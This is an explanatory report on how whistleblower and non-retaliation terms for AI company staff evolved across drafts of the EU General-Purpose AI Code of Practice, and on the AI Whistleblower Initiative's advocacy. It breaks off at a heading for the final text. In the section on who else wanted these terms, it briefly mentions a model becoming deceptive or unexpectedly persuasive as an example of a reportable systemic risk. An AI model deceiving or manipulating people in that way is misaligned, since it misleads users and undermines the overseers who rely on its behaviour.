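# The AI Whistleblower Initiative and non-retaliation terms in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

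## What protection did EU law give AI company staff, and what could the Code add?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary document that sets out how AI companies can meet the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. Independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. Part of the debate over the Code was about whether employees who think a model is dangerous have somewhere to report it, and whether their company may punish them for doing so. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that Karl Koch founded to support AI company insiders with concerns, is associated with the call for the Code to settle both questions. How much the Code could add depended on the protection EU law already gave these employees, which changed on 2 August 2026.

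### The AI Act and the Code

The Code is based on the AI Act, an EU regulation of June 2024. The Act places its heaviest duties for model makers on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most advanced models, whose harms could spread widely across the EU. In practice, whether a model falls into this category depends mostly on the computing power used to train it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it.

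Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and to keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. These duties don't mention employees, but they determine what an employee can later report as a breach. An overview that Koch wrote with Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, gives the example of a worker who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

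These duties are broad, so under Article 56 the AI Office is to encourage codes of practice that fill in the details. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, a provider may rely on a code to show that it complies with Article 55. A provider that does not rely on a code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Providers must meet the duties whether or not they sign the Code, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance.

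Article 56 also lists subjects that a code should at least cover. These include the "measures, procedures and modalities" for managing systemic risk, but not reporting channels or retaliation. The drafters could still include them, and the natural way to do so was to treat them as part of good risk management.

The Commission appointed chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups and draft the Code. The groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical risk mitigation, and the companies' internal governance. Staff protections fell to the governance group, which was chaired by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs. Article 56 lets civil society organisations "support the process", so a group like AIWI could take part.

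### How the Whistleblower Directive works

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, already set minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of certain EU laws at work. It covers employees, former workers, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, the staff of contractors and suppliers, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It also protects whistleblowers' colleagues and relatives, and people who help with a report, from retaliation. Helpers must be natural persons, so, as Koivula and Koch point out, this protection does not cover support organisations.

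Someone who reports a breach must have had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the Directive's scope, but the information can turn out to be wrong. Breaches include acts that follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose, and breaches that have not yet happened but are very likely to.

A worker can report inside the company, to a public authority, or both. Private employers with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel that keeps the reporter's identity confidential, and an impartial person or department must follow up on reports. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Authorities have the same deadlines, but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. Member states should encourage workers to report internally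 first where the company can deal with the problem and the worker sees no risk of retaliation, but a worker may go straight to an authority. A worker who reports to an EU body such as the AI Office gets the same protection as one who reports to a national authority.

The Directive sets stricter conditions for protecting workers who go to the press or the public. It protects them if earlier reports, including at least one to an authority, brought no appropriate action in time. It also protects them if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an authority would be unlikely to deal with it, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation.

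The ban on retaliation is wide, covering dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, bad references, harassment and industry blacklists, as well as threats of them. The rule on proof gives the ban its force. In court, the worker has to show only that they reported and then suffered some harm. The court presumes that the report caused the harm, and the employer has to prove that it had duly justified grounds for its actions. Workers can ask for interim relief while the case runs, and for full compensation. A worker who reasonably thought that a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and no employment contract can waive any of these rights.

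All of this reaches workers through national law, because a directive requires member states to legislate. Koivula and Koch report that every member state had done so by July 2025, but in 2024 the Commission found that several of the national laws fell short in the breaches they covered and in their protection against retaliation.

### Article 87 and the date of August 2026

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. *Article 87*, an annotated page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, pairs the article with recital 172, which states that these whistleblowers "should be protected under the Union law".

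The timing was less favourable to employees, because for a year an employee who reported a provider's breach of Article 55 had no explicit protection. This gap looks more like a by-product of the Act's calendar than a decision about whistleblowers. Article 113 sets a general start date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions for some parts of the Act. The chapter containing Article 55 is one exception and applied from 2 August 2025. Article 87 is in a chapter with no exception, so it did not apply until the general date.

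The Commission took this reading when the AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying that protection under the Directive would "only extend" to reports about the AI Act from 2 August 2026. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* reports a blunter warning from the Commission that staff who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a potential breach of the Act had, at that point, no legal protection against retaliation by their employer. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes confidentiality as the main safeguard in the meantime.

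In the same month, the Commission proposed amending the Act. The resulting AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before Article 87 was due to apply. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028, but Article 87 still applied on schedule. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act, shows no change to Article 87 or to the general date of 2 August 2026, and no new exception that affects whistleblowers. The AI Office's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on the same day, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

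Some doubt remains about how this works in national courts. Koivula and Koch expected member states to be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. Where a national law lists the covered EU acts one by one and omits the AI Act, an employee may have to argue that Article 87 protects them by itself.

### Was the Act already covered as product-safety law?

AIWI did not fully accept that staff were unprotected before August 2026. In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), it argued that the AI Act is a product-safety law and that the Whistleblower Directive already covers such laws.

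The Directive's text makes this hard to defend. The Directive covers "product safety and compliance", but it protects only reports of breaches of the laws "set out in the Annex" for each area. Under product safety, the annex lists the general product safety directive, rules for motor vehicles, rules for weapons and explosives, and the laws on manufactured goods in two annexes of the EU's market surveillance regulation. The AI Act is not on the list, and it contains no provision adding it to the market surveillance regulation's annexes.

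A court also seems unlikely to treat this as an oversight and correct it. The European Union has amended the Directive several times to cover new laws, including those on crypto-assets and fluorinated gases. One of the amending laws, on companies' duties to check their supply chains, has the same date as the AI Act, 13 June 2024. The AI Act's drafters added it to the annex of another directive, on collective lawsuits by consumers, but for whistleblowers they used Article 87, with its start date.

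Article 79 of the Act gives AIWI's position some support. It treats an AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights as a "product presenting a risk" within the meaning of the market surveillance regulation, which fits the general idea that the Act is about product safety. But Article 79 does not put the Act on the Directive's list, and it concerns AI systems rather than the models covered by Article 55.

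There may be a better argument than the one AIWI made. Besides the acts listed in its annex, the Directive covers "breaches relating to the internal market", a category with no list of its own. The first purpose named in Article 1 of the AI Act is the functioning of the internal market. But much of EU law has that purpose, including many of the acts in the annex, and the list would have had little point if the category covered all of them. A court could well limit the category to matters like competition, state aid and corporate tax, which the Directive mentions by name.

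An employee who reasonably but wrongly believed that the Directive covered the Act could still qualify for protection, because the "reasonable grounds" test extends to the Directive's scope. That belief was harder to defend after November 2025, since the Commission had publicly denied it.

AIWI does not seem to have relied heavily on its own argument. In the same post, it warned insiders that they would have no legal protection from retaliation in the EU until August 2026, and told them to see a lawyer before reporting. Its narrower point was sound, and the Commission agreed: conduct that breaches the AI Act may also breach a law the Directive already covered, such as data protection or consumer law, and staff could report it on that basis.

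### What a code could add, and what it could not

The most obvious gap was the twelve months in which Article 87 did not yet cover staff. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, just before the Article 55 duties began, so a non-retaliation promise in it could cover them during that time. The promise would have been hard to enforce at first. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission could not take enforcement action against model providers until August 2026.

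A longer-lasting problem is that the Directive protects reports of breaches, and a company can make a dangerous decision without committing one. A researcher may think a company tested a model carelessly but be unable to name a rule it broke. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad enough to cover many such concerns, but Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether staff can claim protection for reporting risks that come solely from internal deployment, where a company uses a model itself without releasing it. A code could protect anyone who raises a concern about systemic risk, whether or not the concern involves a breach.

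The Directive's ban on retaliation protects staff at companies of any size. Its threshold of 50 workers applies to the duty to run an internal reporting channel. Few companies that can afford to train a model of this class will have fewer than 50 workers, but the Directive counts workers by legal entity, so the small European office of a large American developer could fall below the threshold. A code could require a channel regardless of headcount.

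The more important gap concerns staff outside the EU, because the Directive protects only people whose working relationship is governed by EU law. The AI Act itself binds any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and METR names four American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. An engineer in California can report to the AI Office, but Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* states that the Office cannot protect that engineer from retaliation. AIWI points to a partial substitute in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which may help if the information shows that the company misled its shareholders. A code binds the company that signs it, so a promise not to retaliate could cover all of its staff, wherever they work.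 A code had the most to offer on this gap, because no later date in the AI Act's calendar would close it.

A code could not replace the Directive in court. If a signatory dismisses someone for reporting a risk, the Code is a matter between the company and the AI Office. The Office can ask questions, and the Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act or obstructing its enforcement. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. None of the money goes to the dismissed employee. The Code gives that person no presumption of retaliation, no interim relief and no right to compensation. They might have a contract claim if the company had copied its promise into an employment agreement or a staff policy, depending on national law and the wording.

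A company can also decline to sign the Code and show compliance another way, in which case its staff gain nothing from the Code. A signatory's promise binds only that company, so it does not oblige another company to hire a whistleblower the signatory let go. The Directive, by contrast, forbids employers to blacklist a whistleblower across an industry.

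## What did the AI Whistleblower Initiative ask for, and what is on record?

There is no known submission from AIWI or Koch to the chairs. AIWI has argued publicly for internal reporting channels and strong bans on retaliation, but the documents where it does so came out after the Code was finished and mostly concern American law. They give a fair idea of what AIWI would have wanted from the Code, but they aren't evidence of what it asked for at the time.

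### The organisation and its earlier name

AIWI was called OAISIS while the chairs were drafting the Code. *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), a press release OAISIS issued in Berlin on 12 December 2024, lists Koch and Maximilian Nebl as the group's co-founders. The group changed its name after the Code came out on 10 July 2025. Later that month it still signed its newsletter, *INSIDE AI #16*, as OAISIS and announced that a new name was coming. A press release from AIWI (2025) then described the group as "formerly known as OAISIS". The technology news site The Information puts AIWI's founding in about 2025, which fits the renaming better than the founding, since OAISIS was already describing a year of research in December 2024.

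Third Opinion, a service the group runs, lets someone at an AI company ask outside experts whether a concern is well founded. The insider sends a question anonymously through Tor, a network that hides who is connecting, and leaves out anything confidential. The insider and OAISIS choose the experts together, and OAISIS passes the questions and answers between them. *Launching Third Opinion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an employee who wants to know which non-disparagement terms are standard in Silicon Valley and which might be illegal. Before launching the service, which they called their first offering, the founders talked to more than 50 people in the field over about a year. The launch came two weeks after the deadline for comments on the Code's first draft, so OAISIS was very new when the chairs were taking advice.

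AIWI now also refers insiders to lawyers, many of whom work for free, and offers grants for whistleblowers' defence. Koch is its managing director. According to the biographies in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), he was previously a management consultant and founded a software business that another company acquired in 2023.

### No known submission to the chairs

Searches under AIWI, OAISIS and Koch's name find no submission, post or statement to the chairs from 2024 or 2025, though one could still exist. The chairs used their opening statement to the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* to ask participants and observers for comments through a form on Futurium, an online platform. For the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they sent them a survey. If OAISIS had joined the process, it could have answered either without any public record.

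AIWI's own account of its work does not mention a submission to the Code. As of July 2026, its *Engagement and Advocacy* list had four entries, all from July to November 2025. Two concern the EU: advice on the AI Office's reporting channel, and editorial feedback on an article by Jakub Kryś about EU whistleblower protection. The other two are contributions to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and to a policy brief by The Future Society, another non-profit. Since AIWI lists editorial feedback on an article, it would presumably list a submission too, but the list is incomplete. It has nothing from before July 2025, and it leaves out both the guide that Koch wrote with Koivula and a joint letter to the Commission.

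Other documents don't mention any work by the Initiative on the Code either. Koch's biography in the 2026 guide mentions his work on California's AI law, the guide with Koivula and the AI Office channel, but not the Code. Koivula and Koch note that the chairs recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office, but don't claim any part in that recommendation. The policy pages of the July 2025 newsletter cover a Californian bill and a US Senate bill, but not the Code, which had come out at least a week earlier. An earlier issue may have mentioned it.

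AIWI may have made a private submission or spoken with one of the chairs. It seems less likely that AIWI treated the Code as a major campaign and then never mentioned it.

### What AIWI has argued since

The guide by Koivula and Koch, from August 2025, is the closest in time to the Code, but it consists of advice to whistleblowers and makes almost no demands. They argued that whistleblowing matters because AI moves too fast for policymakers to keep up, while insiders can see problems that nobody outside the company can. They expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to national authorities, which could pass cases on to EU bodies. They also noted that some of these authorities do not accept anonymous reports, and that Ireland had not yet named anyone to receive reports about AI.

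The joint letter is more clearly a request. AIWI's *Joint statement on EU AI Act implementation* describes it in one sentence, as an open letter from several organisations urging the Commission to give stronger guidance on whistleblower protection while member states implement the Act. The page doesn't include the letter's date, text or signatories. The letter is about national implementation, which is separate from the Code.

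The fullest statement of AIWI's views is a July 2026 guide for American legislators by Koch and Abra Ganz, who heads AI policy at the think tank Pour Demain. Like the Directive, many American whistleblower laws cover only reports of breaches, so Koch and Ganz want protection for anyone who reasonably believes that they are reporting a danger to public health, safety or national security, whatever its cause. As a weaker alternative, they would accept a threshold like the one in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, which covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. They object to that law's list of specific ways such a catastrophe could happen, because a new kind of risk might not be on it.

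Ganz and Koch also want to protect "duty speech", the legal term for reports that employees make as part of their jobs. This matters more at AI companies than at most employers because safety researchers and red-teamers (who attack models to find weaknesses) regularly report problems. A company could argue that they were only doing their jobs and were not whistleblowers.

Their list of protected people is close to the Directive's, but it adds outside firms that evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, those firms' staff, and people the company wrongly suspects of whistleblowing.

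They want each company to have an anonymous and confidential internal reporting channel that is independent of executives and the legal team, preferably under the board's control. Whoever made a report would get monthly updates, whereas the Directive allows a company three months to give feedback. Officers and directors would see the reports and the company's responses every quarter. Staff who only tell their manager about a problem would also be protected. The company would have to inform staff of their rights, through workplace notices or an annual written notice that employees acknowledge.

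The remedies Ganz and Koch propose reflect how AI companies pay and hire. They cite self-reported figures showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44–57% of it in equity, so they want compensation to cover lost equity explicitly. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 when he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. Foreign staff in the United States can lose their visas along with their jobs, so Ganz and Koch would let them stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their report. They would also double back pay, set fines as a share of the company's revenue, and make individual managers who retaliate criminally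 liable.

Much of this is outside what a voluntary code can do. But a company could promise four parts of it: the ban on retaliation, the internal channel, the notice to staff, and protection for people who report a risk when no law has been broken. AIWI would probably have welcomed all four in the Code.

Still, the guide is a poor record of what AIWI wanted for Europe in 2024 or 2025, because Ganz and Koch fitted it to American law. For example, they decline to recommend protection for going public because it has no precedent in the United States, although they acknowledge that it is international best practice. The Directive already provides that protection in some cases. They also ask for a weaker rule on proof than EU workers already have. An American whistleblower would have to show that the report contributed to the retaliation, unless the company acted within 90 days of the report,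 while the Directive presumes the connection without a time limit. They name American and international standards and two pieces of American AI legislation as their sources, but not the Code.

### The case for internal channels

Koch argues that internal channels serve the company as well as the public. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article from December 2025, he said that good internal systems reduce misconduct and stop small issues from growing into crises. AIWI supports this with evidence that insiders usually report concerns to their company first. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page from 2025, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's finding that about three quarters of recipients of its whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised the matter internally. In its case studies of named AI whistleblowers, AIWI found that most had done the same, and that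 most cases then went to regulators.

These figures support having an internal channel, but provide little evidence about whether one would work. Someone whose company fixed the problem has no reason to go to a regulator, so both sets of cases leave out internal reports that worked. They also leave out employees who never spoke up.

Ganz and Koch also cite research in which whistleblowers uncovered 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Fraud is easier for whistleblowers to expose than AI risks can be, because it breaks a known law and usually leaves records, whereas a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may be making a judgement that equally expert colleagues dispute. A channel for such concerns needs people who can assess the technical claim, which is why Ganz and Koch want the agencies that receive reports to have AI expertise.

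### The 2025 survey of insiders

AIWI also surveyed people at leading AI companies in 2025. It has published only four anonymous quotations from the survey, with no sample size, recruitment method or list of questions. One respondent knew little about their company's whistleblowing procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The other two, quoted in AIWI's November 2025 post on the AI Office channel, wanted a dedicated place to report concerns.

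AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors. It reported that "a large share" of them did not know or understand their company's internal reporting system, but gave no figure. At least one former insider said managers would automatically find out if an employee took training on how to report internally.

The quotations show that some insiders have these worries, but not how common the worries are. AIWI chose which quotations to print, and people who answer a whistleblower organisation's questions are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. The bias could run in either direction, since people with a grievance may be keen to answer and the most frightened may not answer at all. The quotation about subtle consequences is still useful because it describes harm that would be hard to catch with a ban on retaliation. An employee who stops getting interesting projects may never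 be able to prove why, whereas a dismissal leaves a record.

AIWI has since started a second survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not at the French developer Mistral. As of June 2026, AIWI had not published its report. To check that respondents work at these companies, AIWI recruits through routes that give some indication of who is answering, asks questions that only an insider would find easy, and removes contradictory responses. These checks can keep out impostors, but they don't make the volunteers representative of staff. That would require a random sample, which is hard to draw without the companies' help.

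### Who else wanted these terms

In June 2024, three months before drafting of the Code began, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover the risks they feared. They also wanted companies to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. OAISIS cited the letter when it launched Third Opinion.

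It is unclear which organisations put such requests to the chairs. ALLAI, a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, made a similar request in its comments on the first draft. It asked for accessible channels through which "societal stakeholders" could report systemic risks and serious incidents, such as a model becoming deceptive or unexpectedly persuasive. But ALLAI had the public in mind and did not ask for protection for employees. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) publicised its comments on the third draft, in which its three main concerns were transparency, fundamental rights and copyright. Blueprint for Free Speech wrote in November 2025 that it and other organisations had been advocating an external channel for AI whistleblowers "for some time", but did not say whether they had raised it with the chairs.

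The chairs could have thought of internal channels and a ban on retaliation without a submission from any of these groups. The Directive had required both from many European employers for years, and the employees had argued in their letter for applying the idea to AI risks before the first working group met.

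## How did the three drafts treat internal channels and retaliation?

The chairs addressed whistleblowing from the first draft onwards, using the Whistleblower Directive as their starting point. The first draft contained a vague promise of channels and protection, and the second listed the Directive's main duties. The third, four months after the first, had a one-sentence ban on punishing workers who contact the authorities, and its commitments no longer included internal channels.

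### The first draft

The chairs published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 14 November 2024. Measure 19 quoted Article 87 of the AI Act and committed signatories to "implement whistleblowing channels" and give "appropriate whistleblowing protections to covered persons and activities". It did not say whether the channels had to be internal, who the covered persons were, or which protections were appropriate. The Directive was presumably meant to settle these points.

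The only specific duty, in Sub-Measure 19.1, was for companies to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for whistleblower complaints, "provided such a mailbox is operational". The AI Office did not open its channel until a year later, so the duty would not have applied at first.

The whole draft was thin, and the chairs said they had not had time for detailed proposals. They asked below Measure 19 which other parts of the Directive the Code should highlight or clarify, and whether "additional whistleblowing measures" would help companies assess and reduce systemic risk. The second question let participants propose protections beyond those in EU law.

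Participants had two weeks to answer. The response from ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, shows the form's limits. Each organisation could respond once. For Measure 19 it could pick one of four ratings, from removing the measure entirely to leaving it roughly as it was, with 500 characters to explain the rating and 500 more to suggest improvements. The questions about model documentation allowed 2,000. Organisations could attach longer papers, but the instructions were to repeat the content in the text fields to make sure the chairs engaged with it. ACT commented on the neighbouring measures but left the text fields on whistleblowing empty.

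The AI Office kept the responses confidential, which may be why there is little public record of what AIWI or anyone else told the chairs about whistleblowing.

### The second draft

The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and published the second on 19 December 2024, three weeks after the deadline. They warned that the feedback they had added might not remain in later drafts. The whistleblowing text, now Commitment 18 of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), was much longer. The chairs explained that "a variety of stakeholders" had wanted the Code to repeat the Directive's most important obligations.

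Signatories with more than 50 employees would set up channels and protections "as per" the Directive. The chairs listed the Directive's main requirements: confidential internal channels, an impartial person or department to handle reports, deadlines for replying, proper records, clear information about how to report, and protection from "all forms of retaliation". They encouraged smaller signatories to do the same, and in particular to ban retaliation and to remind employees every year of the AI Office mailbox.

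Most of what went beyond the Directive was in six "potential" key performance indicators (KPIs), which were meant to show whether a company was keeping its commitment:

- a written policy that lets employees report wrongdoing anonymously and without fear, and that explains how protection differs between jurisdictions
- a plan for telling employees and others about the protections and channels
- training or other awareness work at least once a year
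- an anonymous internal reporting route specifically for concerns about models with systemic risk
- records of AI-related reports, sorted by type of concern
- records of how quickly the company responded and acted

The anonymous reporting channel was the most ambitious of these. The Directive lets member states decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, and it protects reports of breaches, whereas this indicator covered any "concerns" about the models. The indicators are the part of the three drafts closest to what AIWI later recommended to American legislators, though there is no evidence of a connection.

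The chairs also addressed whistleblowing elsewhere in the second draft. Measure 12.2(e), in the section on preventing theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), called for "clear and public security whistleblower policies which prohibit retribution". Measure 12.5 in the same section called for background checks on staff with access to the weights and for training on how to report "insider threats". These two measures could have clashed, because an employee who copies files to support a report can look like a thief. Measure 20.2 required companies to keep evidence of their whistleblower policy, and Commitment 14 encouraged them to reward staff for flagging risks internally.

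Commitment 18 was detailed but had a weak legal basis. The chairs presented it as a way to fulfil obligations under Article 87, and a signatory could have argued that it had no such obligations until August 2026. The phrase "as per" the Directive also brought in the Directive's limits, so an engineer in California, or anyone reporting a danger that broke no law, might have gained very little.

### The third draft

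After receiving 336 submissions on the second draft, the chairs published the third on 11 March 2025. They changed the commitment's title from "Whistleblowing protections" to "Non-retaliation protections" and cut its text to one sentence. Under Commitment II.13 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories commit to "not retaliating against any worker providing information about systemic risks" from their models to the AI Office or, where appropriate, to national authorities, and to telling workers at least once a year about an AI Office mailbox, if one exists. The chairs added no Measures to explain how to fulfil the Commitment.

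The Directive's duties, including the duty to have internal channels, moved to a passage labelled "Potential material for future Recital". A recital explains the background to a text and does not normally create duties. Larger companies in the EU would still have needed an internal channel, but under national law rather than the Code.

The chairs also removed the six indicators when they cut KPIs from the entire Code, and they told stakeholders not to expect KPIs in the final version. The list of documents that companies had to keep no longer included evidence of a whistleblower policy.

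| | First draft, Measure 19 | Second draft, Commitment 18 | Third draft, Commitment II.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis given | Article 87 | Article 87 | Articles 55 and 56 |
| People protected | "Covered persons", undefined | Those the Directive covers | "Any worker" |
| Internal channel | "Whistleblowing channels", no detail | Required above 50 employees, encouraged below | Only in possible recital text |
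| Retaliation | "Appropriate" protections | All forms barred, as under the Directive | Barred for reports to authorities |
| AI Office mailbox | Tell employees | Tell covered persons | Tell workers every year |
| Indicators | None | Six proposed | None |

The chairs gave outside researchers more detailed protection than they gave employees. In the first draft, they only suggested that companies assure independent researchers of "non-retaliation against legitimate research activity". By the third, Measure II.11.2 barred "legal or technical retaliation" against outside assessors for testing a model after its release or publishing their findings. In return, the assessors had to follow rules on matters such as user data and give the company up to 30 days' notice before publishing. An employee who published the same findings would have had no protection under Commitment II.13.

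### The chairs' reasons

The chairs explained the change in a note below the Commitment. Some stakeholders had worried that a summary of the Directive might diverge from it and create legal ambiguity, but several small companies and civil society organisations wanted the Code to refer to the Directive. The chairs compromised by moving the reference to a recital.

The concern about ambiguity was reasonable. Commitment 18 applied to companies with "more than 50" employees and encouraged those with "less than 50", which left out companies with exactly 50, although the Directive requires them to have a channel. The chairs also gave the three-month deadline for feedback without saying when it started. But the chairs could have corrected these small errors, and they had already written that the summary did not affect the Directive's full application.

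Ambiguity is also a weak reason for dropping internal channels altogether, because the chairs could have left in a short commitment to run a confidential channel for concerns about systemic risk without summarising the Directive. They did not explain why they chose not to.

The chairs' other reason concerned small companies. Stakeholders had objected that the Directive does not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees, and the chairs responded by "deriving a modest nonretaliation requirement from Article 55(1)(b)", the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The objection seems to rest on a misunderstanding, because the Directive's size threshold applies only to the requirement to set up internal channels. Staff of small providers in the EU were therefore already largely protected from retaliation, and Commitment II.13 repeated that protection without requiring the internal channel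 they lacked.

Even so, Article 55 was a better basis than Article 87 because it applied a year earlier and made protecting informants part of managing systemic risk. If a signatory punished someone for contacting the AI Office, the Office could have treated this as a sign that the company was failing in its duties as a provider.

### What the companies objected to

The chairs did not say who had complained about ambiguity, or how many of the 336 submissions mentioned whistleblowing. Some of the companies' lobbying papers are public because the companies also sent them to German ministries. In these papers, the companies attack much of the second and third drafts, but none objects to the whistleblowing terms.

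The broadest is the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* (2025), a joint paper by providers of general-purpose models. Google's German subsidiary sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister (2025), the German parliament's register of lobbying. In the governance section, the providers criticised Commitments 14, 15, 16, 17, 20 and 21, but not 18.

Some of their demands would have affected whistleblowers indirectly. They wanted the chairs to delete Commitment 20 because it duplicated other paperwork, which would have removed the duty to keep evidence of a whistleblower policy. They also wanted major changes to Commitment 12, on security, where they wanted to remove the rules on storing and accessing model weights but not the security whistleblower policies.

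Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economy ministry papers on the second and third drafts in February and April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* (2025), Microsoft complained that many commitments and KPIs were too prescriptive or redundant. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it wanted to make external assessment optional and end mandatory reporting of "near-misses", or serious incidents that almost happened. Making external assessment optional could have weakened the protection for outside assessors, which was part of the same measure. Microsoft did not object to Commitment II.13.

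Industry objected strongly to KPIs in general. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), an industry paper on the second draft, argued that KPIs "set perverse incentives" and would distract companies from real safety work. The chairs may well have dropped the whistleblowing indicators because of these broader objections, since they removed all the KPIs while simplifying the Code.

The companies' silence on whistleblowing is only weak evidence that they accepted the terms. Their survey answers were confidential, and Google also sent the German government a 102-page paper on 15 January 2025, the day comments on the second draft closed. A company might also avoid opposing whistleblower protection in a document that could become public.

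The complaint about ambiguity sounds like the providers' arguments on other subjects. In their joint paper, they objected that the preamble to the copyright section created uncertainty by mixing existing law with interpretation. The chairs named small companies and civil society as supporters of a reference to the Directive, so larger companies are the most likely source of the complaint. But member states also took part in the process, and a government lawyer could easily have made the same point.

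### What employees lost and gained

The biggest loss was protection for internal reports. A researcher might tell a manager that the company tested a model carelessly, and be dismissed a week later. Commitment 18 would have covered this case if the Directive did, but Commitment II.13 would not have, because the researcher had not yet contacted an authority. Such cases are probably typical, since AIWI's evidence suggests that most whistleblowers go to their company first. The wording of Commitment II.13 also gave cautious employees a reason to go straight to the regulator, although the Directive encourages them to report internally first and the companies presumably wanted that too.

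In the second draft, the chairs only encouraged companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", which included rewarding internal warnings. The third draft may have helped a little by making this a firm promise, in Commitment II.10. A company that dismissed people for raising concerns would have had trouble claiming to have a healthy risk culture, but the Commitment's text does not mention retaliation.

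The third draft also protected fewer kinds of people. The term "worker" would cover few of the job applicants, shareholders and helpers that the Directive covers, and it might not cover former employees. The draft also didn't protect anyone who went to the press, even in the cases where the Directive does.

Without the indicators and the record-keeping, the AI Office would also have found it harder to check whether a company was keeping its promise. It could have asked for the policy, the number of reports and the response times under the second draft, but under the third it would mostly have had to rely on hearing from the person who suffered retaliation.

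In return, workers no longer had to show that their report concerned a breach of the law. Information about systemic risk was enough, and they did not need reasonable grounds for believing it. The Commitment applied to signatories of any size and set no geographical limit, so it would have covered the engineer in California. There was still some doubt about whether it covered models a company keeps for its own use, because the preamble limited the Code to models within the scope of the AI Act.

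The effect of this trade depended on where someone worked. Staff of large companies in the EU lost little, since national law still required an internal channel, and they gained protection for reporting dangers that broke no rule. Staff in the United States gained a clear ban on retaliation, in place of a commitment that may not have covered them. The third draft was therefore probably better for most people at the leading developers, but only if they were willing to take their concerns to a regulator in Brussels before raising them at work.

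## What does the final text require, and whom does it protect?

The final text mentions non-retaliation and internal channels only as examples of good practice. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 10 July 2025) has ten safety commitments, down from 16, and no longer has a separate one on non-retaliation. A version of that commitment remains in Measure 8.3, which is about companies' "risk culture".

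### What Measure 8.3 requires

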